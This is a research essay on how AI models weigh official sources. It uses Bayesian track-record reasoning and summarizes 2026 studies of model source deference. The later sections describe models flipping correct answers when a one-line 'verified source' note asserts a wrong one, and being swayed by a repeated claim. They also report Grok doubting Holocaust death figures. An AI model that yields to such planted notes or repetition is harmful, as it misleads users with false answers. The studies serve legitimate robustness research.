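If the record is short, the share of correct statements needs correcting. A body that has been right once out of once has a perfect score, but nobody should be certain of its next statement. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible level of accuracy before the record is considered. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the next statement is right is then the number of correct statements plus one, divided by the total plus two. This is 67% for one out of one and 19/22, or about 86%, for 18 out of 20. With 18 out of 20, the same prior also gives a 95% chance that the body's true accuracy is between about 70% and 97%.

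A uniform prior relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should spread their confidence evenly over the possibilities. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, points out that this rule gives inconsistent results when people divide up the possibilities differently. For example, an assistant could spread its confidence evenly over how often the body is right, or over how often two of its statements are both right. The choice hardly matters for the 20-statement record, where starting from pairs gives 87% instead of 86%. But with no record, starting from pairs gives 67% instead of 50%.

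Beddor argues that a prior is justified if it reliably tracks the world. For an institution, this favors a prior based on the records of similar institutions. If similar institutions are right 95% of the time, and the assistant gives that rate as much weight as 20 observed statements, a record of 18 correct statements out of 20 leads to an estimate of 92.5%. If they are right only 60% of the time, the same record leads to 75%. With a record of 180 out of 200, the two estimates are 90% and 87%, so the choice of prior matters much less.

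### From a rate to a claim

The 86% is an average over past claims, many of which may have been easy to get right. Suppose a state department tells every town its water is safe, and 95% of towns have safe water. The department is right 95% of the time, but its statement gives a resident no information, because it would have said the same thing if the water were unsafe. The IMF's April forecasts of growth for the following year are nearly as uninformative, since always predicting growth would have been right almost as often.

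Bayes' rule separates what a statement adds from what was already likely. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an institution is to make a statement if the statement is true than if it is false. If an institution makes a statement 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 9. A statement that started at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. A statement that started at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19, or about 32%. The institution is equally careful in both cases, but the second statement is more likely to be false than true.

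An assistant can calculate the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds that an institution's past claims of a given kind were right by the odds that claims of that kind are true in general. The ratio is about 1.03 for the IMF's April forecasts of growth, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. It is about 32 for the IMF's forecasts of recession made in October of the year they cover.

For the body with 18 correct statements out of 20, the estimate of 86% means odds of about 6.3 to 1. If half of all claims of that sort are true, the likelihood ratio is also 6.3, and a new claim with a prior probability of 5% rises to only 25%. If 80% of such claims are true, the ratio is 1.6 and the new claim rises to 8%.

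An institution's silence can also be evidence. An institution that asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones is silent about 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so its silence lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 10%. This applies only if the institution has looked into the matter and would normally announce what it found.

### When the body has something to gain

A stake in the outcome can raise the rate at which an institution asserts false claims, even if its staff know as much as before. If that rate rises from 10% to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.25, and the institution's assertion raises the probability of a claim from 50% to only 69%.

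An institution's statement is more convincing when it goes against the institution's interest. Suppose a ministry admits 30% of real accidents and wrongly reports one in 1% of the cases where nothing happened. An admission is then 30 times as likely when there was an accident as when there wasn't, so it raises the probability of an accident from 5% to 61%. A denial lowers it only from 5% to just under 4%, because the ministry also denies most real accidents.

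The 40% should come from evidence, such as the institution's past statements when it had a similar interest at stake. Almost every institution has some motive to mislead, so an assistant that raises the rate whenever it can imagine a motive will end up doubting everything, even the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which Grok doubted.

### Two bodies or one

When two bodies reach the same conclusion independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two ratios of 9 give a combined ratio of 81, which raises the probability of a claim from 50% to about 99%. If one body just copied the other, as the followers copy the guru in Goldman's example, its agreement has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

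| Starting probability | One body (ratio 9) | One body with an interest (ratio 2.25) | Two independent bodies | Two bodies, one copying the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 11% | 81% | 32% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

An assistant often can't tell whether a body ran its own tests. If there is an even chance that the second body copied the first, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Together, the two bodies' statements then raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 94%.

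Separate organizations can share a cause of error. The philosopher Claveau discusses OPERA, an experiment whose physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos had traveled faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, was only partly independent, since it measured neutrinos from the same beam in the same underground laboratory. A fault in the beam's timing could have misled both teams. But the main fault was a badly connected cable in OPERA's own equipment, so ICARUS could expose the error by measuring the normal speed.

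Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of an intelligence agency that receives several reports of weapons of mass destruction in a foreign country. The reports seem to confirm each other until the agency learns that all the sources used the same flawed approach. The weakness health agencies share is often a single trial they have all read.

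Agreement between independent sources is especially strong evidence for a specific and unlikely claim. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50% chance of identifying a strain of bacteria correctly and otherwise name one at random. If only two strains are possible and both laboratories name the same one, it is 90% likely to be right. If 100 strains are possible, it is 99% likely to be right, because two laboratories guessing at random would rarely pick the same wrong strain. The argument fails if both laboratories tested the same contaminated sample.

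### Updating on the claim and the source together

So far the body's reliability has stayed fixed while the claim's probability changed, but a strange claim is also evidence about whoever makes it. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, most people become only slightly more open to the idea, if at all, and trust the stranger much less on other subjects.

In 2003, Bovens and Hartmann proposed a simple model of this, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with a later one. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it asserts claims at random. Let *h* be the probability that the claim is true, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source asserts the claim. After the source asserts it, the probability that the source is reliable becomes:

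*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

If *r* is 80% and *a* is 50%, the source asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, like the body in the earlier example. When it asserts a claim that had a 5% probability of being true, that probability rises to 32%, and the probability that the source is reliable falls from 80% to 29%. If the claim had started at 95%, the probability that the source is reliable would have risen to 88%.

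Trust in the first source can recover if other independent sources then make the same claim:

| Sources that have made the claim | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| One | 32% | 29% |
| Two | 81% | 72% |
| Three | 97% | 87% |

Madsen and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in people. Their participants trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim, then more as other sources confirmed the claim. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as attending the same low-quality school. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) also found that people lowered their opinion of a source after unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough.

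The model suits witnesses better than agencies. It assumes that a reliable source never makes mistakes, so, as Merdes and colleagues note, the probability that a source is reliable falls to zero if it says yes, then no, then yes about the same claim. The same would happen to an agency that reversed its advice because of new data.

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model avoids this by letting a source's accuracy take any value, from always right to always wrong. An assistant using it can conclude that a source is usually wrong and treat its statements as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another.

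### Grading sources by one's own opinions

Both models are partly circular, because the person judging the source relies on beliefs that may be wrong. Merdes and colleagues describe a reader, Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and trusts an acquaintance less for claiming that they do. By the same reasoning, someone who believed the opposite would trust every health agency less. Each would then give less weight to evidence that could change their mind.

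*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that even a small bias can have a large effect on which sources people trust. The people in its model never learn the true answers, so they judge sources by how well the sources' reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfect source will then also have a correlation of 0.1 with that reasoning. A worthless source that shares the person's bias, and so has a correlation of 0.05 with their reasoning, will look half as accurate as the perfect one. If the person's reasoning had a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, a worthless source with the same 0.05 correlation would look only 6% as accurate. Reading a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because the person judges all of them by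 the same biased standard.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, simulated groups whose members updated by Bayes' rule as they talked to each other, and found that the groups polarized under a broad range of conditions. They polarized even when members couldn't update their trust in each other, though more slowly. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, studied a simpler case in which two people see the same mixed evidence. Different initial trust in the sources was enough to drive their opinions apart, but different initial opinions about the claim were not.

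The main reply is that the procedure may still be rational. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) argues that people who carefully follow their evidence can end up divided, and that discussions that divide a group often improve its beliefs overall. It would also be odd to learn nothing about a source from an absurd claim. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives this reply limited support. It shows that public evidence can push Bayesian agents toward opposite extremes on several issues at once, but that they cannot polarize in some stronger ways.

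Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often change in predictable ways. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect in advance to become more confident, because they should already have raised their confidence to match. This suggests a check for an assistant. If its developer can predict that reading more about an agency will lower the assistant's trust in it, whatever the reading contains, the assistant is not updating properly.

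Olsson's reply defends the reasoning but doesn't make it accurate, and calibration requires accuracy. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, agents received ten reports from one source. Agents who revised their trust in the source after each report were, on average, about as accurate as agents who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, had already found this for Olsson's model. Agents who began by trusting a consistent liar never discovered the lying, because the lies agreed with each other.

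An assistant should base its trust in an agency mainly on past statements that later evidence has confirmed or refuted. Without such statements, it gains little by adjusting its trust each time the agency agrees or disagrees with what the assistant already believes. The exception is when the agency claims something clearly absurd, if the assistant's reason for rejecting the claim doesn't come only from the agency's rivals or critics.

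### Which past statements count

An assistant that uses settled statements to judge a new claim must decide which ones resemble it. Statisticians and philosophers call the chosen group a reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but the assistant must still decide when the statistics are reliable enough.

Suppose a health agency has been right in 180 of its 200 settled statements, but in only 3 of its 6 forecasts about new outbreaks. Confidence in its next outbreak forecast would be about 90% based on the full record and 50% based on the outbreak forecasts alone. The assistant can combine the two by treating the full record as if it were ten outbreak forecasts, nine of them correct. Adding the 3 correct forecasts out of 6 gives 12 out of 16, or 75%. If the agency later reaches 30 correct outbreak forecasts out of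 60, the estimate falls to 56%, because the full record then has little effect.

The broad record deserves more weight when accuracy varies less from one kind of statement to another. If agencies that count cases well usually also forecast outbreaks well, the count record could be much stronger evidence than ten forecasts. If the two skills are unrelated, it should get almost no weight. An assistant's developer could estimate how closely such skills are related from the records of many agencies.

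Someone who has already decided to distrust an agency can pick a class of statements that makes it look bad, such as its statements about masks in February 2020. To prevent this, scorers should choose the classes before looking at the results. They should also group statements by what could cause errors in them. Statements that depend on the same data, method and incentives belong together, even if they concern different diseases, and statements about the agency's own failures belong in their own class.

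### After a change of leadership, staff or procedure

Beddor notes that some philosophers define reliability by how a method performs under normal conditions. Similarly, an institution's record is a guide to its new statements only while the conditions that produced the record continue. If the leaders, staff or procedures have changed, the assistant can give each statement from before the change a fraction of the weight it gives to one made since.

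Take the body that was right 18 times out of 20 and suppose that, under new leadership, it has been right in two statements out of five. The estimate then depends heavily on how much the old record counts:

| Weight of each old statement | Chance that the next statement is right |
|---|---|
| Full | 78% |
| One half | 71% |
| One tenth | 53% |
| None | 43% |

There is no standard rate for discounting an institution's older results, and a fixed yearly rate would be wrong for most institutions. A statistical office may use the same methods for decades, while an agency can lose half its experts in a month. When an institution changes, it is better to estimate the chance that the change affected its reliability, then revise that estimate as new results come in.

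Suppose an institution has been right 90% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that a new director has reduced its accuracy to 50%. Its next statement then has an 82% chance of being right. If that statement is wrong, the chance for the following one falls to 68%. After three errors in a row, it falls to 51%, because the institution's accuracy has almost certainly dropped. An assistant that simply added the three errors to the old record of 18 out of 20 would still put the chance at 76%.

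How much an assistant discounts an institution's track record should depend on who produces the new statement. After President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, the same staff kept collecting the employment data by the same published methods. The firing was a reason to watch the bureau closely, but a weak reason to discard its record on employment. If political appointees rewrite a scientific page themselves, as critics say happened at the CDC, the record of the scientists who used to write it is very little evidence that the new page is accurate. Bad records should also count for less after some changes, for instance when a water department replaces the managers who hid test results and starts to publish every sample.

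### When there is hardly any record

An institution's new errors can take years to discover, and for many kinds of statement nobody has recorded how often it was right. In these cases, an assistant has to rely on how the institution works. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, discuss a similar choice between calibrating a scientific instrument by testing it on known cases and using theory to explain why it should be reliable. Merdes and colleagues add that people who use a medical test needn't learn its reliability from their own experience, because it had to pass extensive trials before anyone could sell it.

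The most useful procedural evidence about an institution shows what makes false statements harder for it to produce or more damaging to its interests. If an institution with a stake in a claim would assert the claim 40% of the time when it was false, and publishing raw data deterred three-quarters of those false assertions, the rate would fall to 10%. The assertion's likelihood ratio would rise from 2.25 back to 9, even though the institution still had a stake in the claim.

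Such procedures vary in how much they help. Published data helps only if someone outside has the skill and motive to check it. Outside review is weak when reviewers see only the finished text, which may partly explain why only about half of the peer-reviewed social science papers in the SCORE project replicated. Penalties can replace one kind of error with the opposite kind. If a regulator faces a scandal over every dangerous drug it approves but none over the useful drugs it delays, its reassurances deserve more confidence and its warnings less.

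This kind of evidence was available in Flint in July 2015, since the state's environment department was judging water whose treatment it had approved, and residents couldn't easily see which samples it had left out. Suppose such a department would call safe water safe 99% of the time and unsafe water safe 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.4 (0.99/0.70). If complaints had lowered a resident's confidence that the water was safe to 70%, the spokesman's statement should have raised it to 77%, which is far too low for anyone to "relax" about lead. The 70% rate for unsafe water is a guess, but the ratio would still be below 2 if the rate were 50%.

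### Bounded distrust

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Bounded Distrust* (2022) that biased institutions mislead people in some ways and almost never in others, so a reader who knows the limits can learn a lot from a source they distrust. In his first example, a liberal sees Fox News report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. The liberal should believe it, because Fox slants its coverage but doesn't invent mass shootings.

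Alexander's example for conservatives is a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx. Most of its sentences were literally true but misleading. For instance, its evidence that Lincoln regularly read Marx was that he read a newspaper Marx wrote for. Hardly anyone checked that article, whereas every major institution examined the 2020 election. So a conservative who distrusts the Post can still believe its report that nobody rigged the election.

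Alexander applies the same reasoning to experts. Swedish researchers faced misconduct complaints after publishing figures that showed immigrants committing a disproportionate share of some crimes, which he takes as a sign of political bias. But he knows of no statement by Swedish criminologists flatly denying the figures. Climate scientists have jointly and openly said that people are warming the planet, and he thinks they would not have done so if it were plainly false. If experts would readily make a statement when it is true but balk when it is false, whether they make it is strong evidence of whether it is true.

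In Bayesian terms, Alexander claims that one institution's statements have very different likelihood ratios. A specific assertion that others can check has a high ratio, and an insinuation in a headline may have a ratio close to 1. He also describes Soviet harvest reports in which "good" meant a bad harvest and only "glorious" meant a decent one. A reader who knew the code could form well-calibrated beliefs about the harvest from reports that were literally false.

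In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Alexander's central idea but argued that Alexander was relying on rules that institutions had largely stopped following by 2022. He thought that institutions now faced milder consequences for breaking them, and doubted that anyone could be sure where the limits now were. He would still believe the Yankee Stadium report, for reasons that an assistant could check one by one. The claim is specific, people would quickly find out if it were false, and a false report would hurt Fox badly and gain it little. The report also goes against Fox's interests, since the network opposes gun control. If a network that favors gun control reported a shooting without footage, his confidence would fall to about 95%.

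Mowshowitz also warns that a source may save its credibility for an occasion when a lie is worth losing it, which he calls the source's "One Time". A long record of honesty should therefore count for less if the source stands to gain much more from this statement than from any in its past, because it has not faced the same temptation before.

Neither writer scored a set of past statements, so their evidence is a handful of examples, and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a reader who trusted officials' plain assertions but not their hints would have believed the US surgeon general's claim about masks in February 2020. Mowshowitz's reasons would have supported more caution, since nobody could quickly check the claim and officials badly wanted to save masks for hospitals.

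A user who distrusts an agency also has no reason to accept an assistant's assurance that the agency wouldn't lie about something like this. The assistant would do better to explain what would happen if the statement were false, such as who would notice and how soon, because the user can check that without trusting the agency or the assistant.

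## How much weight do current models give to official sources?

Language models usually favor official sources over strangers and social media users, and many will drop a correct answer when told in a note that a "verified source" disagrees. But repeating a rival claim just once can reverse the preference for official sources. Most of these measurements use invented agencies or unnamed authorities, so they are weak evidence of how much a model trusts the CDC or any other real institution.

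Researchers have tested models for source preference, which determines which side a model takes when two sources conflict, and for source deference, the tendency to accept a claim because of who supposedly made it. Deference does the most harm when the model would have answered correctly on its own.

### When two sources disagree

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, prefer. The test used facts about invented people, buildings and events, so no model could know the answers. Each of 7,440 pairs of statements gave conflicting values for one fact, such as two birth dates for the same person. One date might come from an invented town's civil registry, and the other from an invented newspaper, a private individual or a random social media username.

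The researchers measured how much a model's answer changed when they added sources. Suppose a model gives 50% to the first of two dates when neither has a source, and 70% when a registry supports the first and a stranger supports the second. Its preference for the registry over the stranger is 20 points. They showed every pair in both orders because models also tend to favor an answer for its position.

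All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

Preferring the registry is reasonable, because each invented agency was the kind that would hold the record in question, and a registry is usually a better source for a birth date than a stranger. But an invented agency has no track record, so the test can't show whether the preference was too strong or too weak. The test also leaves out claims that an agency has a reason to distort, such as a ministry's account of its own accident. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that no ranking of sources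 is right in every context.

The models were clearly overconfident when neither claim had a source. Another version of the test let them reply that the question can't be answered, which was the right response in such cases, but seven of the 13 gave that option a probability below 3%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to choose without reasoning first. Newer assistants that reason before answering may do better.

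### The same claim twice

The models stopped preferring government sources when a weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues gave the models conflicting claims from a government agency and a social media user, then repeated the user's claim under the same name. Although the repetition added no evidence, all the models then leaned toward the user's claim, with an average shift of about 30 points.

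When two different users made the same claim in separate tables, the shift was similar, about 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government source. The evidence was the same in both layouts, so the models were mostly responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people making the claim.

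This matters for assistants that search the web, where hundreds of pages may copy one press release. An assistant swayed by repetition could favor a rumor over an agency, or an agency over a careful critic whose findings appear on a single page.

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a prompt telling models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition, helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The second combined a prompt about credibility with fine-tuning one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. Before the training, repeating a claim that had no source shifted the model's preference away from the government by 46 points. The second remedy reduced this shift by 79.2%, to about 10 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government claim over one without a source.

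The training makes a model consistent but not necessarily calibrated. A model that gave an agency too much weight before the training would still do so afterward.

### A note from a "verified source"

In the experiments with invented people, the models had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions, where they could use what they knew. They asked each question twice, the second time with a one-line note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct.

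They also tested a note in which the user claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers that the source flipped | Effect of the user's note, compared with the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | About 1% as large |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% | 26% as large |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 19% as large |
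| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | No increase in errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | Neither note had an effect |

The scoring program could read only 77% of Gemini's answers, but Kumar and Chopra consider Gemini's result genuine because the same notes changed the answers of every other model. A high flip rate is therefore not inevitable.

The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a note, and then gave it a wrong one, so every flip was an error. Following notes could still be a good policy if most of them are right. GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of the questions correctly without a note. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's. When the two disagree, the source will be right about 60% of the time, so the model should switch if it has no information about its answer beyond its average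 accuracy. If its confidence in a particular answer is 99%, it should keep that answer, because the source would then be right in only about 16% of disagreements.

A calibrated model would therefore give up only the answers it was unsure of. Grok's 87.5% is hard to defend, since a model that gets nine in ten trivia questions right should be nearly certain of many of them. The note also gave no reason to believe that anyone had verified anything, and anyone can type "verified" into a webpage. Yet in the five open-weight models, that word flipped the most answers, while a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest.

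### Agreeing with a source and agreeing with a user

AI companies increasingly train their models to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with users just to please them. This training may do little to reduce the models' deference to sources. GPT-5.4 made no more errors than usual when a self-described expert user endorsed a wrong answer, but its error rate rose by 34.5 percentage points when a "verified source" endorsed the same answer.

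Kumar and Chopra looked for the difference inside the models. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with a note from a source endorsing a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for prompts without a note. This gives a "source direction", which is how the activations shift when a source endorses an answer. They found a "user direction" in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered, and counted how often the model still agreed with each kind of note.

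| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with the source | Change in agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | User | −11 points | −42 points |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 points | +8 points |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 points | −16 points |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64 points | −37 points |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0 points | −34 points |

Removing each direction mostly affected agreement with the corresponding kind of note. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement have different causes, because with a shared cause, removing either direction should have reduced both about equally. The separation is only partial in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

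The two directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 would mean they were identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who. In a second experiment, they left the prompt unchanged and shifted only the part of the activations that differs between sources and users. Shifting this part from source toward user removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of agreement.

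That is good evidence for three open-weight models. The researchers couldn't separate deference to sources from the general assistant persona in OLMo 2, and Gemma 4 had no direction that reliably controlled its behavior. Outsiders can't run these experiments on GPT-5.4 or Grok because the companies don't give them access to the models' activations.

Removing a related "authority direction" is another possible remedy. It reduced agreement with wrong sources on trivia questions from 43% to 5% in Qwen 3.5, but only from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS, and it hardly changed agreement in Gemma 4. The altered models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though these tests were small enough to miss a loss of 6 to 14 points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right. A model that ignored every source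 would do very well on their measure but would be useless for questions about anything that happened after its training.

### The rank of the endorser

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with an added line saying that a person of a certain rank thinks the answer is, for example, B. The endorsed answer could be correct or wrong. For medicine, the four ranks ran from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

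Endorsements from higher-ranking people generally had more influence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 36 points when a physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy by only 2 points when the answer was wrong, but by 13 points when it was right.

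The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. Entropy fell by 0.26 when the physician was wrong and by 0.62 when the physician was right, so the model's own knowledge still had some effect, though too little to prevent the error.

This pattern is mostly sensible for such a weak model, although Mammen and colleagues call it a vulnerability. If the physician's errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the question, input from any physician who is right more than about 48% of the time makes the model more accurate. A physician who is right 80% of the time would raise its accuracy from 54% to about 78%. The same deference would be harmful in a model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly.

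The study also concludes that models trained to reason are about as easy to mislead as other models. The evidence for that is weak, because the researchers read each model's probabilities for the answer letters and didn't let it write out its reasoning. One of the reasoning models got only 26% of the medical questions right without help, hardly better than guessing among four options.

To reduce a model's deference to experts, Mammen and colleagues compared its activations for answers written in a professor's style and in a high-school student's style, then subtracted the difference. This moved accuracy back toward its normal level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. None of the texts they compared mentioned anyone's rank, so a model may process an expert's tone and an expert's title in similar ways, and an official press release has both.

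### Familiar names

Models also favor some real sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested models' preferences among well-known news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Different models tended to prefer the same ones, and their choice of news stories depended largely on the outlet rather than the content.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured how much such a preference can harm a user's search results. It had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers that met a list of requirements. When the better item came from a less favored source, the models still chose the item from a favored source about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one fewer requirement. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item.

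Models had this preference partly because they lacked information and relied on assumptions about the source instead. Supplying the information reduced the preference, and so did a prompt that countered those assumptions. Neither study tested government agencies, but if the same is true of official statements, an assistant that can read an agency's data should rely less on the agency's name.

### Official rules in the United Kingdom

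Strong deference is right when an institution makes a statement true by issuing it. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about UK public services, including benefits, taxes and immigration. The researchers, working with the Open Data Institute, a London research organization, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the government's website. They treated gov.uk as the only authoritative source. That assumption is nearly right for rules, although official guidance can misstate the law.

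A second language model split each answer into claims and checked them against the official answer. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of claims in the answer that the official answer supports with how much of the official answer those claims cover. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The models occasionally fail badly, which those averages don't show. GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so most of its answers were nearly perfect and some were very poor. A user who asks one question about a benefit can't tell which kind they got. When given no examples to imitate, no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

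The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the official text contained but still scored 0.87, so the checker, a small Llama model, almost certainly counted many of the extra claims as supported.

According to ODI, models that say less sometimes make more errors because they bring in information from across the web instead of keeping to government sources. The scores partly support this. When the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six shortened their answers, and five of those scored lower. But the drops were mostly small, and the benchmark doesn't record where a wrong claim came from, so a model that misremembers a rule gets the same score as one that trusts a blog over gov.uk.

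The UK government has also tested its own assistant, which answers from official pages. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, so about one answer in ten was still wrong even with official pages as the source.

### False claims from foreign states

Assistants also have to recognize when a state is spreading falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT,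 Gemini, Claude and Grok, all 30 questions.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the false premise. NPR also found that chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often.

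In September 2025, Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims twice as often in NewsGuard's regular tests as they had a year earlier. By then, companies had given chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline a question. The two results come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure how much chatbots have improved since.

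Some failures in NPR's test came from trusting a reputable name. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, possibly because harder questions had fewer good sources.

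Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This fits the laboratory finding about repetition.

All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything a foreign government said would have got a perfect score. The test shows that chatbots can often reject foreign governments' false claims, but not whether they accept true claims from the same governments. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. NPR asked them only in English, which may have raised the chatbots' scores.

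### The language of the question

The same model can describe a government more favorably in one language than in another. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Across many countries, they also found that models were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

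Waight and colleagues attribute this to training data. Where a state controls the press, much of the text in that country's language repeats the state's views. They acknowledge that their comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but state media can supply a large share of the text in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur.

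*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Their answers followed the Chinese state's framing in 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones. This difference was about the same for models of different origins, so the developer's country doesn't explain it. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, so users more often got a slanted answer than no answer.

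The language of a question also affects which sources an assistant cites. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined seven AI systems and found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own news outlets when the question was in the country's language, and 6.0% when it was in English. Prompts in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as prompts in English did.

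In the local language, state-controlled outlets got citations almost exactly in proportion to their traffic, while comparable commercial outlets got only about 60% of the citations their traffic would predict. The AI systems may therefore be under-citing commercial news more than favoring state media. An assistant may also cite a state outlet to correct it rather than endorse it.

These differences between languages are evidence of miscalibration, even if we don't know how reliable each government is. A ministry's record is the same whatever language the question is in, so if a model's confidence in the ministry's factual claims changes with the language, at least one of its confidence levels must be wrong.

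### The company that made the model

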